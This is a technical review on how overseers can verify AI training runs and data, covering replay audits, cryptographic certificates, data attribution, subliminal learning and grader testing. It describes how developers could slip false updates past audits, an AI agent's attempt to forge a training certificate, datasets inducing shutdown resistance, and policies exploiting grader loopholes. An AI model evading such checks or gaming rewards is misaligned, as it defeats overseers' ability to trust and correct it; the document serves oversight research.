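In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) fingerprint the weights with a *sketch* similar to Freivalds's test. Their software multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with only a few columns and hashes the much smaller product $\theta Q$. If someone changes the weights by $\Delta$, the sketch stays the same only if $\Delta Q = 0$. When $Q$ has $l$ columns, any $l$ of its rows are linearly independent, so a change to one row of weights can leave the sketch unchanged only if it alters at least $l+1$ weights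 in that row. With 20 columns, changing 20 or fewer weights in a row always alters the sketch, at least in exact arithmetic.

Each update adds a record to a *hash chain*. The record contains the sketch of the weights before and after the update, a hash of the optimizer state, hashes of the training batch, and a hash of the previous record. Editing an old record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next record. The software also signs each record with a key that it discards after one use, so a developer cannot sign a new version later.

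The batch hashes cover every passage of a fixed minimum length, so an overseer who holds a benchmark's questions can check whether any of them appeared in the declared training data. This would directly test a declared exclusion, the kind of rule that reportedly failed at Anthropic.

The software replays about 1% of updates during training. It chooses them using a hash of the record, which includes the sketch of the new weights, so the developer has to commit to an update's result before learning whether the software will check it. The software replays an update by rerunning a sealed copy of the declared update program and checking that the sketch and the optimizer state each match the original. Liu and Sharma also limit the program's size, because a large enough program could contain hidden training data.

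They prove that if each false update goes undetected with probability at most $\epsilon$, then $k$ false updates all go undetected with probability at most $\epsilon^k$. When a replay always exposes a false update, $\epsilon$ is 0.99 at the 1% replay rate, and 250 false updates all go undetected with a probability of about 8%. The worst-case guarantee is far weaker because a replay compares only one randomly chosen weight directly and relies on the sketch for the rest. If a false update leaves the optimizer state unchanged, passes a 20-column sketch, and alters just 21 of 2 billion weights, the theorem guarantees only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of detecting it.

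Liu and Sharma tested whether such a small change could be useful to an attacker by training a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently on chosen text while trying to keep its sketch unchanged. The sketch exposed every attempt they report. They also inserted, removed and swapped training sequences, and the detection rates closely matched the predicted ones.

An outside verifier doesn't need the training data or much computing power, because the replays happen on the developer's own machines. However, the verifier must trust the program that performs them. The proof assumes that a cryptographic system certifies this program. The working version uses an obfuscated program instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behavior, extract its code or modify it.

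This is a strong assumption about someone who controls the machine. As a test, they gave the AI agent Kimi K3 a copy of the software and eight hours to produce a valid certificate for a run with undeclared data. It failed, but they call this a minimal exercise, not a professional security audit. A developer with a reason to cheat could spend far longer.

The guarantee also requires the developer to register each run in advance and not abandon it. Otherwise, a cheater could restart until the random checks missed every false update. The verifier must also inspect the starting weights separately, because the certificate covers only the training that follows.

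The overhead for an honest developer is modest. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. Liu and Sharma measured this on two GPUs that spent much of their time exchanging data, so some of the extra work did not add to the training time.

### Choosing which updates to replay

Xia, Xu and Wang consider a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The auditor may see the data and checkpoints, and replays updates independently. They ask whether the auditor can find cheating with fewer replays by looking first at updates that seem unusual.

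In ReplayAudit, the provider commits to a record of every step. Each record includes the reported loss (the model's error on that batch) and the size of the change to the weights. The provider saves a full checkpoint every few steps and seals the whole sequence with a final commitment. The auditor picks steps at random only after the sequence is sealed. In the full design, the randomness comes from a public source that publishes a new value after the seal, so neither side can choose it. The prototype generates its random numbers locally.

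The auditor draws steps by stratified sampling, scoring each step by how far its change in loss and its weight change lie from the run's typical values. The top 15% of steps form a high-anomaly group that receives 80% of the draws, or as many as its size allows, and the remaining draws come from the other steps. The scores rely on reports that the provider writes and may falsify, so they only determine which steps the auditor checks. The verdict depends on a replay from the last checkpoint before the chosen step up to that step.

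Xia and colleagues tested the full procedure on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted seven, and stopped after rejecting step 35, where the provider had reported a weight change of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 exposed the other two faults. The random audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, because checking those eight steps meant replaying 34 steps, counting repeats.

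To measure whether the ranking saves work, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and made versions with planted faults. For each version, they calculated how many steps the auditor must draw for a 90% chance of selecting a faulty one. They timed audits of that size on the honest run, because an audit of a faulty run could end early with a rejection.

| Planted fault | Faulty steps in the top 15% | Uniform draws needed | Stratified draws needed | Median audit time, stratified against uniform |
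|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

A higher learning rate makes the weights change more, so the affected steps tend to rank high. Most skipped updates did not rank high. In longer runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, the top 15% contained 9 of 15 steps with altered learning rates but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

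These savings depend on knowledge that a real auditor lacks, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of draws using the positions of the faults they had planted. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of cheating can use the ranking to look for it, but otherwise should probably draw uniformly. The provider could also report smoother numbers to keep false steps out of the top group, although replaying any such step would show that its numbers were false.

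SciCheck tests whether training statistics can be used to reject a dishonest run without replaying any of it. A verifying scientist first trains a reference model, then uses a second model to judge whether the statistics of a submitted run look like honest training. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on runs in which the submitter had stopped early and filled the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. None of the statistical detectors they tried could separate these runs from honest ones much better than chance.

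Replaying random segments did catch partly invented runs. With ten segments per run, the full system missed 31% to 47% of runs whose last tenth was invented, but it caught every run whose second half was invented. Checking ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure needed 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining, mainly because of the reference run. The largest model tested had only 500,000 parameters.

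### When honest results differ

Replay compares two results, which often differ slightly even when the same update was computed honestly both times. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

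*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and others round twice. Some treat the smallest numbers as zero. Random-number generators differ between platforms, so the same seed can produce different draws. The order of the training examples can also depend on how many GPUs the developer used.

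One response is to accept small differences between the replayed and recorded weights. SciCheck measures the difference as a share of the distance the weights moved during the segment, and sets the limit from honest replays. For one type of image model, that limit ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. Under the looser limits, cheating could pass the check. In one case, the submitter had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the limit of 0.65.

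Exact comparison leaves no such room but makes training slower. Xia and colleagues forced the GPU to perform its operations in a fixed order and saved the complete training state. Using the same type of chip and the same software, they reproduced all 2,100 steps they tried bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training the 7-billion-parameter models this way took 13% to 50% longer, depending on the length of the training examples. Nearly all of the extra time came from the fixed order, while hashing and record-keeping added less than 1%. The provider's training is slower on every run, whether or not anyone audits it.

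An outside auditor may not have the same type of chip. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs operations in the same order on different hardware. With RepOps, training a model with about 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on one type of GPU and almost five times as long on another. Donaghy and colleagues extended the library to runs on many machines. They also held constant the order of the training data and the way the machines combine their results.

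They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single consumer GPU or an ordinary processor and compare it bit for bit. Training was about five times slower than with standard, optimized software. Partly for that reason, they used only a tenth of the data that went into a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores lower than that model on benchmarks.

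### Catching a single false update

Exact replay gives a conclusive check of an update, but only if someone replays that update. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that many volunteers each replay a few of Open-1B's around 85,000 steps until they have covered them all. Together the volunteers would repeat the entire run, though no one person would do much of the computation.

*Refereed delegation* also covers every step, and it needs only one honest party besides the referee. The client hires two providers to run the same training. If their final hashes agree, the client accepts the result. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. In Arun and colleagues' version, the dispute proceeds as follows.

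1. Each provider sends the referee hashes of a few dozen checkpoints. The referee finds the first one on which they differ, so the error lies between that checkpoint and the one before.
2. The providers rerun this stretch and send hashes at shorter intervals. They repeat the process until they reach the first update on which they disagree.
3. Within that update, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee finds the first operation on which their records differ.
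4. If the providers agree on the operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee computes that one operation and rejects the provider whose answer is wrong.

Computing a single operation takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training to settle a dispute. This method catches a single false update among 100,000 as reliably as a large fraud, as long as one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes agree and the client accepts a false result. The two providers also need software like RepOps, because rounding differences would otherwise cause disputes between honest providers.

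Running everything twice at least doubles the bill, which an overseer with a small budget wants to avoid. The method suits the reward component better. In the coding pipeline, a second company could grade all 128,000 rollouts for $1,280, and the overseer would rerun the tests only where the two sets of scores differ.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short mathematical certificate that a computation on committed inputs gave the stated result. It reveals nothing else about those inputs and needs no second provider. A developer could use one to prove that every update followed the declared rules without revealing the data or weights. For the fine-tuning system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof rules out swapped samples, skipped or reordered updates and altered settings, except with negligible probability. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that developers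 can fold the proofs of individual steps into one certificate for a whole run, and recommends starting with fine-tuning methods that train a small add-on and leave the base model fixed.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, and Balan and colleagues report that it takes under a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds per update for an image network of about the same size. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take almost three years. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof generally takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. At that ratio, proving the 840 chip-hours of reinforcement learning reported in *CODESKILL*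 would take more than 8 million chip-hours.

An older system, VeriML, reduces the cost by proving only randomly chosen iterations, but then a single false update will usually escape again.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by having the developer prove the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. This prevents the developer from tuning the model to a known test or substituting another model. By adding up separately measured operations, they estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it has the same limits as any other test of a finished model.

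The technique could be more useful for reward models, because scoring an output usually takes one pass through the model. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable reward-model service. If each proof took 50 seconds, proving 300 randomly chosen scores would take about four hours on one GPU, and proving all 128,000 would take 74 days. Proving scores for long coding trajectories would take longer than for the 512-token texts that Liang and colleagues used.

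| Method | Chance of catching 1 false update in 100,000 | Main cost | What the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay 300 random updates | 0.3% | 0.3% of the training, plus storage and slower exact arithmetic | That the developer could not predict the draw |
| Training Witnesses, checking 1% of updates | At most about 1%, unless the records themselves conflict | Up to 19% more training time | A program on the developer's machine |
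| Volunteers replay every update | Certain if they are honest | Training about 5 times slower, plus the whole run again | The volunteers |
| Refereed delegation | Certain if one provider is honest | At least twice the training | That the providers do not collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every update | Nearly certain | Roughly 10,000 times the training or more | The cryptography |

All of these methods need a computation that someone can repeat or write down exactly. Human labelling doesn't meet this requirement, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that efficient proofs are still possible if the source of each judgement signs it.

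### A bad reward, computed faithfully

When a loose test accepts a patch that does not fix the bug, replaying the grader gives the same wrong pass. A second company running the test would get the same result, so no dispute would arise. A zero-knowledge proof that the declared test accepted the patch would also be valid.

Replay can miss a failure of fidelity if the overseer checks the component against its code instead of its declaration. When chains of thought reached Anthropic's reward code by mistake, the code presumably ran as written, so rerunning it on the recorded inputs would have given the same scores.

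Data collection has a similar gap, because a replay begins with a committed dataset and cannot show how the examples got there. Balan and colleagues found that no existing pipeline makes data extraction and processing fully verifiable. Xia and colleagues leave harmful data out of their threat model if the provider committed to it before training, because every update on such data replays correctly. Donaghy and colleagues likewise say that an audit of Open-1B does not remove the model's biases. The audit does establish exactly which data the model learned from, so an auditor looking for the source of a bias can search the right dataset.

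## Predicting what collected data will teach a model without training on it

An overseer who knows exactly which examples a model was trained on still has to work out what the model learned from them, and reading them may not help much. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that turned out to make Anthropic's deployed model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

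They also tested how well people can predict such effects by reading the data. They built thousands of ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 examples, each of which gives a model at least one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read datasets from a set of 64 and guessed which behavior each would cause. A random guess was right half the time because many datasets cause several behaviors. The researchers were right 63% of the time.

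A frontier AI model was right in 86% of trials, but this figure overstates its ability. It named the behavior the dataset was built for in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown". Since 67% of the datasets cause that behavior, someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would probably have scored higher than the researchers. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

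### The question and its direct answer

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state the problem formally. Each example $i$ in a pool has a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the developer trains on it and 0 if not. The training procedure $A$ turns the list of weights $w$ into a trained model, and a measurement $\phi$ turns the model into a number, such as its loss on a test question. Together they give

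$$f(w) = \phi(A(w))$$

Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, adding one changes its weight from 0 to 1, and replacing one example with another does both. The goal of *data attribution* is to find a function that gives nearly the same answers as $f$ but takes much less compute.

Retraining gives $f(w)$ directly, but measuring a single example's effect takes many runs because that effect is usually smaller than the chance variation between runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a design that uses 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples individually. For each of 50 random seeds, it trains one model on all the data and 50 models that each leave out a different example. Applying this design to all 50,000 demonstrations in the invented coding pipeline would take about 2.5 million runs.

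### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates these effects from one trained model. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how the fitted parameters would change if an example's weight changed very slightly, then extrapolates from that rate of change to removing the example entirely.

At the best fit, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. A little extra weight on example $z_i$ upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move until the sum is zero again. How far they move depends on the *Hessian* $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the fit. The resulting change in the test measurement is

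$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_i} = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted parameters, $\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and $\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the test loss.

A model with two parameters shows the calculation. It predicts $a + bx$, and its loss on an example is half the squared error. The training data has five examples with $x=0$ and $y=0$, four with $x=1$ and $y=2$, and a faulty one with $x=1$ and $y=7$. The average $y$ at $x=1$ is 3, so the best fit is $a=0$ and $b=3$. The Hessian and its inverse are

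$$H = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 5\\ 5 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & -0.2\\ -0.2 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

The faulty example's gradient is its error, $3-7$, times $(1, x)$, or $(-4,-4)$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ gives $(0,-0.8)$, so this example affects only the slope $b$. A test question with $x=1$ and $y=1$ has a loss of 2 and a gradient of $(2,2)$. The influence is therefore

$$-(2,2)\cdot(0,-0.8) = 1.6$$

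More weight on the faulty example would raise the test loss. Removing it takes away one unit of weight, so the predicted loss is $2-1.6=0.4$. Refitting the model without the example gives $b=2$ and a loss of 0.5. The estimate is 0.1 too low because it follows a straight line from the current fit, and removing one example in ten is a large step.

### What breaks in large networks

The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a large network has a much more complicated shape, and developers usually stop before reaching any minimum. The final weights also depend on the random starting point and the order of the data. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian is a matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to write down. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which handles each layer separately and replaces its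 part of the matrix with products of much smaller matrices.

The scores can also reflect the wrong kind of similarity. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the examples with the highest influence often share words with the test question and little else.

*Datamodels* (2022) avoids the Hessian by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a simple formula that predicts a model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. This takes a lot of compute. TRAK (2023) uses gradients again, but compresses them with random projections and averages over a few trained models.

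To test such methods, researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual test losses. A correlation of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Most methods that can be run on large networks have performed poorly on this test.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, predicts much more accurately by computing the influence exactly. It works backwards through every update of a training run, using the chain rule to find how each example's weight affected the result. With 1% of the data removed, its predictions for a small image classifier had a correlation of 0.96 with the real losses, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.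 MAGIC is less accurate when more of the data is removed, because it has to extrapolate further along a straight line.

These figures describe one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the data so that only the data could change the outcome. They also needed training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and ordinary procedures sometimes need adjusting to do so.

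Each MAGIC measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An overseer who wants to know the effect of removing one particular batch of data should therefore retrain once without it. MAGIC is worthwhile when the overseer doesn't know which examples to suspect, because one calculation scores all of them.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested approximations that need less compute, on a problem closer to an overseer's concerns. The problem was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful material in one narrow field starts to behave badly in others. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of other questions were misaligned. They scored every training example by its influence on those answers, removed a fifth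 of the data, and retrained 12 times for each choice of what to remove.

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random examples | About 45% |
| Highest influence | About 40% |
| Lowest influence | Almost 55% |

The influence scores contain information about what the model learned that harmfulness ratings do not, since removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. But removing the high-influence examples still left a model that misbehaved 40% of the time. Every example in the dataset was bad advice, and even those with low influence taught some misalignment.

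The scores also worked best on the model that produced them. They helped filter data for a different family of models, but less well. An overseer who can't access the developer's model and computes influence on an open model instead should expect weaker results.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a way to test attribution methods without retraining, by checking whether a method ranks documents known to support a fact above all others. A method can pass this test and still wrongly predict how the model would behave if those documents were removed from its training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have most influenced a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

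### Screening data through a model's activations

Paulo and colleagues needed a misaligned model before they could score the data that caused the misalignment. To get a warning before fine-tuning, an overseer has to work with the current model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed a four-step procedure for this that uses *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy.

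1. Collect the model's responses under instructions that encourage the trait and under instructions that discourage it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives the trait direction $v$.
2. Run each training prompt $x$ with its training response $y$ through the model, and record the activations $a(x,y)$.
3. Let the model write its own response $y'$ to the same prompt, and record $a(x,y')$.
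4. Project the difference onto the trait direction, and average over the dataset.

For one example, the projection difference is

$$v^\top\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

The third step matters because a model learns little from responses it would have written anyway. If a model is already sycophantic, training it on sycophantic responses may not change it.

In the original experiments, how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait direction correlated with how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. That distance can only be measured after training. The researchers could calculate the projection difference beforehand, and datasets with a larger difference also tended to produce a stronger trait.

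Kowal and colleagues later showed that the influence function formula reduces to roughly the projection difference if the Hessian and the terms that link activations to weights are all replaced by the identity matrix. They tested the projection difference on four datasets in which half the examples were misaligned, by ranking the examples, filtering them and retraining. In many settings it did about as well as influence functions. It took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. At that speed, screening 50,000 examples takes about two hours, though long coding trajectories would take longer.

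This partial replication supports using the projection difference to rank examples within a dataset. It did not test the original claim that a dataset's average difference predicts how far training on the dataset will shift a trait.

A later result counts against that claim. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code moved along a misalignment direction when researchers used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all its weights on the same data. The projection difference depends only on the data and the starting model, so it is the same in both cases, and a forecast based on it must be wrong in one of them.

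A persona vector also requires the overseer to name the trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement for preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, and ran statistical tests to find the features that differ between preferred and rejected responses. Someone then checks the list for concepts the model should not learn. They found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards.

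### Small proxy runs

Developers choosing between datasets often train a small model on each one and pick the dataset that gives the best small model. This repeats part of the work, but at a small enough scale to be practical. The method is useful only if the datasets rank in the same order for the large model.

*DataDecide* (2025) measured how often small models rank collections of pre-training data in the same order as larger models. The project trained models of several sizes on 25 collections and compared the collections two at a time. Models with 150 million parameters and models with 1 billion agreed on which collection was better in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes gave better decisions for the same amount of computation.

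The accuracy of predictions from small models depends heavily on what is measured. On many benchmarks a small model does no better than chance, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that a small model's loss on generic text is a poor guide to later benchmark scores. *DataDecide* got better predictions by measuring how much probability the small model gives to the right answer, which can improve long before the model starts answering correctly. With this measure, more than 80% of decisions based on small runs were correct on several benchmarks, including two for code, using 0.01% of the computation.

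The learning rate used to train small models also affects how well they predict the results of large ones. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. An overseer reviewing a developer's proxy runs should therefore ask which learning rate the runs used. It is uncertain whether the same figures hold for frontier models, since the large models in *DataDecide* had only 1 billion parameters.

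Benchmark scores are easier to predict than side effects, because everyone knows in advance what to measure. The best evidence on side effects comes from Ye and colleagues, who found their datasets using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and then fine-tuned five other models on each. In a 14-billion-parameter model of the same family, 82% of the datasets caused the same behavior as in the small model, so a small run can often give a correct warning. Because they kept only datasets that had affected the small model, their study can't show how often a small run misses an effect that appears in a larger one.

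Small runs were also less reliable for datasets whose effects were hard to predict by reading the examples. When AI auditors could predict a dataset's effect this way, the effect appeared in all five other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% when none of the auditors could. Some effects did not recur even when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same model again, so one proxy run per dataset is not enough.

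### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The hardest known test for all these methods is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described it in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated their experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

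1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They removed every answer that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers from a copy of the model that had no such instruction.
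5. They asked both students to name their favorite animal.

In several cases, students trained on the teacher's numbers named the teacher's favorite animal more often, as in the original study. The effect was much larger for politicians. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, and the student whose teacher had favored Trump did so in about 78%. But the effect reversed for elephants, dogs and tigers in one model, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait.

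A simple statistical classifier could barely tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A stronger classifier might do better, but this one had a clean control dataset for comparison, which real overseers lack.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs then also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student also acquires the trait. In their experiments, traits did not pass between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated families of models.

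Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the condition is not strict. They trained many students of small models and counted those that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
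| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model therefore makes the effect far stronger without being necessary for it.

Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training, so a behavioral test with a different prompt could easily miss it. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the training prompt and in 12.9% with no prompt.

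Screening data with a model's activations works only slightly better than reading the data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over a training dataset, added the average to its activations while it answered test questions, and treated its answers as a forecast of what training on the data would teach it. They used datasets from which people and AI models had removed every visible reference to the target. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing. The forecasts for one 14-billion-parameter model were mixed.

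| Target of the hidden preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. An overseer who doesn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose the strength that way. The forecast for pandas took about 18% of the computing time of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning would have taken less than six times as long to compute and shown the actual result.

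No one appears to have tested influence functions thoroughly on this kind of data, but there are two reasons to expect problems. Influence functions need a trained student and a trait to measure, and the signal may be spread across many examples. Tang and colleagues replaced all of a teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only each number's frequency, and this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models. Where a trait depends on frequencies across the whole dataset, removing a few suspicious sequences would change little. In other models the signal may be more concentrated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which most of the effect disappeared after ignoring a small set of tokens on which teachers with different traits would have made different predictions.

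A proxy run can detect a subliminal trait, but the result depends heavily on which model is used. A small model from another family would probably show little or no effect, even if the data strongly affected the developer's model. The overseer should therefore fine-tune a copy of the developer's own base model, along with a control copy. The overseer still needs to know which traits to test for.

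An overseer should therefore check where the data came from as well as read it. In the invented coding pipeline, if an earlier version of the same model produced the 50,000 demonstrations, the conditions for subliminal learning are close to ideal, and confirming that the patches work doesn't show what else the model might pick up. The developer can record which model wrote each example and under what instructions, and commit to that record along with the data. The overseer can then test the teacher model directly for unwanted traits, which is much easier than looking for them in the examples it wrote.

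In some forms of training, such as *on-policy distillation*, the teacher writes no text for an overseer to read. The student writes all the training text after the opening prompts, and the teacher only supplies the probabilities it would give to each next token. Tang and colleagues removed texts that mentioned bears, but a preference for bears still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. An overseer would therefore have to examine the teacher or its probabilities.

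## Testing automatic graders with known answers and deliberate attacks

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates most of its own training text, so screening a dataset beforehand reveals little about what the policy will learn. What it learns depends on the reward component. If the rewards come from a grader, an overseer can test the grader more directly than a dataset, because it will score any work it is given, including work the overseer already knows the correct score for.

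### Wrong passes and wrong rejections

Besides wrong passes, a grader can make *wrong rejections*, in which it rejects correct work. *Checking the Checkers* writes $\rho^+$ for the share of incorrect outputs that pass and $\rho^-$ for the share of correct outputs that fail. On average, an incorrect output then earns a reward of $\rho^+$ and a correct one earns $1-\rho^-$. GRPO compares each attempt with its siblings, so learning depends on the gap between these two averages:

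$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the tests accept 10% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong patches is 0.7, compared with 1 for perfect tests. The policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At a gap of zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below zero, wrong patches earn rewards more often than correct ones.

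The same error rates do more harm on hard tasks. If 8 of 16 attempts are correct, this grader passes 6.4 correct patches and 0.8 wrong ones on average, so 11% of the passes are wrong. If only one attempt is correct, it passes 0.8 correct patches and 1.5 wrong ones, and 65% of the passes are wrong.

These calculations assume *random* errors, which do not depend on the task or output. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the output, such as its format. A systematic wrong pass is *exploitable* if the policy can produce outputs with that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

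The kind of error a grader makes can matter more than its error rate. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals, though another model collapsed at 30%. In a second experiment, on arithmetic tasks, the grader accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. The policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The policy did not learn to exploit a different trigger that worked only half the time.

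Different graders also tend to err in different directions. Rules that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key err mostly by rejecting correct work because of its notation or format. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. AI judges tend to accept too much, and some have approved a response containing only a colon. Unit tests often make both errors, so an overseer has to test graders with both correct and incorrect work.

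### Re-scoring stored rollouts

When a developer changes a grader, the overseer can run the old and new versions on the same rollouts. Because both versions score identical work, chance differences between rollouts can't affect the comparison. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* describes a command for this in NeMo Gym, the company's software for reinforcement-learning environments. The command scores stored rollouts with the changed grader, which might have a new threshold or judge prompt, and saves the new rewards. This avoids running the policy again, which takes more compute than scoring.

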